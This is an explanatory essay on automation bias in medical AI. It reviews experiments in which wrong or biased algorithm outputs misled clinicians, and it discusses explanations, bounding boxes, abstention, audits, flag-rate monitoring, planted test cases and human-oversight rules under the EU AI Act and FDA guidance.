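An explanation should let a clinician judge whether an AI's output is well founded. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states in a study published in *JAMA*. According to HealthDay News (2023), the clinicians assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI as a baseline. They also saw six AI predictions, with or without explanations depending on their group, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized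 patients* (2024).

Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% with a standard model and its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The explanations showed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a highlighted region shows only which area the model relied on. The clinician still has to recognize that low bone density is no reason to diagnose a lung disease, and may instead assume that the region matters for a reason they don't know.

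In the skin-disease study, Xu and colleagues compared four displays. One gave only the algorithm's prediction and confidence, and the other three added a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. They tested all four on 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The algorithm was right on 10 of each person's 12 images.

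| Display | Change in accuracy when the algorithm was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 37% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 38% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 39% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 39% |

The last column uses the earlier formula, dividing the gain by the sum of the gain and the loss. The ratio hardly varies, which suggests that the more persuasive displays made people follow the algorithm more without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. The written explanation still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain prediction, because most of the predictions were right.

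Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors, but it is weaker evidence than that because their accuracy had little room to fall. If their unaided accuracy of 11.5% also held for the cases with wrong suggestions, the 153 physicians together would have given only about 44 correct answers on those cases without AI.

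The algorithm's suggestion was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' top diagnosis after seeing it was right in only about 33%. So they ranked another diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was correct. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may have come from a reluctance to follow any advice.

Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was about eight points larger than with written explanations, but that difference could easily be chance. Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy better than they did without AI.

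The format of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. Spitzer and colleagues randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The gains from the brief answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

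Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors, but in their study it worked better than the ranked list and no better than the brief answer, which gave almost no explanation. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of readings with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% with the brief answer, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list, depending on whether the list's explanation was also wrong.

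Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with brief answers, partly because they followed correct advice somewhat more often and partly because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning, compared with 75% when it answered briefly. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy.

The ranked list did badly even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. However, the formats gave wrong answers on partly different cases, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

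### Boxes and records

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) changed two display features that a hospital could easily alter. They asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

The first round had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists received a result of "normal" or "abnormal" for each image, supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had chosen all the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In one of these rounds, the radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI result, and in the other two they believed that it would keep the result in the patient's file. In the last round, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".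 The analysis covered five radiologists and excluded a sixth who had suspected the study's real purpose.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" (4 cases) | Healthy patients sent for CT when it was "abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

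The damage from wrong results is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefits of the two remedies are much less certain. Five radiologists reading four cases make 20 readings, so the fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box amounts to two or three readings. The fall from 86.0% to 80.5% with deletion is about two readings out of 40. Deletion also seemed to reduce missed cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

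The condition with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the fourth time, so practice could explain the improvement. The boxes appeared only on images labelled "abnormal", so it is odd that they would help readers catch cancers on images labelled "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked images.

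Boxes drawn around a supposed abnormality can also make people trust a wrong result more. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that a 2024 experiment found physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, some participants saw these boxes, while others saw similar images from earlier cases.

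Even unreliable AI results had a benefit in an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. When the AI correctly gave a result of "normal", radiologists cleared about 90% of healthy patients, compared with 77.3% without AI, according to the paper's supplement.

Deleting results might ease the fear of blame, which the mock-juror study suggests is well founded. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment, so the effect might be larger in practice. But a hospital that deletes its algorithm's results can't investigate a missed cancer properly or notice that the scores have drifted. It could instead keep the results in a log outside the patient's file, though a court might still be able to obtain them.

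### Lower thresholds and abstention

The Norwegian results for Vara show that a lower operating point can flag many more examinations for each extra cancer. The lowest-scoring 70% of about a million examinations contained 732 cancers that readers found or that surfaced within two years, and the lowest-scoring half contained 363. Flagging half of all examinations instead of 30% would therefore add 369 cancers and about 203,000 examinations, or roughly 550 examinations for each extra cancer. Many of those cancers would probably not have been visible, so the number of extra examinations per visible cancer is probably higher.

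Readers then have to separate the few correct prompts from many more false ones, which the London arbitration panels already had trouble doing. Unflagged cancers also become rarer, which gives readers less reason to search for them.

An algorithm can also abstain, giving no output when its confidence is low and leaving those cases to the clinician. Vara's software already does something similar in Germany, giving mammograms with middling scores neither a tag nor an alert.

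Suppose an algorithm is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and 35 of these errors fall among the 200 cases with middling scores. If it abstains on those 200, it makes only 15 errors on the other 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%. It cannot mislead the clinician on the cases it skips, but the clinician gets no help with them, although they may be the hardest.

Abstention does not prevent the other 15 errors, because the algorithm gives those wrong answers with high confidence. It may even make them harder to catch, since a clinician who knows that the algorithm abstains when its confidence is low has more reason to trust the answers it does give.

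Confident errors are common enough to matter. The radiography experiment included one. At Stanford, the hip network needed an operating point of 0.0001, which implies that at least one fractured hip scored barely above that, a score at which nobody would set a network to abstain.

This happens because a score reflects how closely an image resembles the training examples, and an unfamiliar image can by chance resemble healthy ones. Software could in principle also abstain on unfamiliar images, but Liu and colleagues point out that the complexity of medical data makes it difficult to define which cases lie outside the range of the training data.

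### Audits and monitoring

An audit before use can find some of these confident errors because it compares outputs with correct answers, whatever the algorithm's confidence. Liu and colleagues base part of their audit on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a system could fail, ranks the risks and plans a response to each. An audit can lead to a rule that doesn't depend on vigilance, such as excluding patients with abnormal hip bones, among whom the Adelaide audit found a cluster of errors. Liu and colleagues also propose "hard stop" thresholds for high-risk situations.

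Audits take experts' time and need test cases with reliable answers. Liu and colleagues warn that the engineering method has problems with reproducibility and completeness, so two teams may well produce different lists. An audit also describes the algorithm only as it was on the day of the test.

Monitoring has to cover later changes, and Liu and colleagues want users and developers to share this work.

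The quickest check is to count how many examinations the algorithm flags on each machine. Suppose a clinic reads 200 mammograms a week from one machine and the algorithm normally flags 23% of them, about the rate on the Siemens and GE machines in St Gallen. The clinic would expect 46 flags a week, give or take 12. If a software upgrade lowered the rate to 5%, as on the Philips machines, the clinic would see about ten flags and could notice the problem within a week, instead of waiting years for interval cancers.

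Counting flags reveals only changes that affect many images. If an update lowered the scores of one rare type of cancer, the number of flags would stay almost the same. A hospital can look for such changes by running each new version of the algorithm on a fixed set of images of known cancers. This test doesn't help when the X-ray machine's software is upgraded, because the stored images were made with the old software.

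### Planted test cases

None of these checks measures whether the reader is still paying attention. To test this in airports, security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the screener soon learns whether they caught the fake. A breast screening programme could similarly mix in old mammograms of proven cancers that its algorithm had scored low.

A reader might see only three or four cancers a year that the algorithm doesn't flag, far too few to measure how often the reader catches them. Fifty test cases would add only 1% to a yearly load of 5,000 examinations and could be enough to estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points. The reader would also get prompt feedback.

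But the test cases would make unflagged cancers about 15 times as common, which would give the reader good reason to search harder and to act on weaker findings. The reader might catch more real cancers, but would probably recall more healthy women too. The measured rate would therefore be a poor guide to how readers perform without test cases. The programme would also have to disguise the old images well enough to pass as new, and stop any recall letter prompted by a test case from reaching a patient. The method remains largely untried on radiologists who work with an algorithm, so its benefits there are a guess based on other fields.

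### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

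The 2026 Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act requires two people to check separately before anyone acts on a match from certain biometric identification systems, but it has no equivalent rule for diagnosis.

American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Some software that gives written advice can qualify, but software that analyses medical images cannot, so mammography and fracture tools remain medical devices. The exemption therefore treats an explanation as a safeguard, although the evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors is weak.

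*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green's review of 41 policies, concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight such policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe and shift responsibility from those who built or bought them to the staff who use them. In a hospital, a radiologist who missed a cancer that the software had left unmarked could take the blame for failing to oversee the software, even if most radiologists would have missed it too.

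The best reply is that Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it for effective oversight. Regulators could therefore require a manufacturer to show how many of its product's errors typical readers catch. The NHS eye-tracking experiment measured this for one mammography tool with ten readers and 60 cases, so such a test need not be expensive. A manufacturer with a poor result would have to improve the algorithm or the display before selling the product. Green himself makes a similar proposal, that agencies should produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

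Under a weaker reading of Article 14, the manufacturer could satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual. Such a warning would probably achieve little, since in the first Qazi trial planted errors lowered the scores of even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course.
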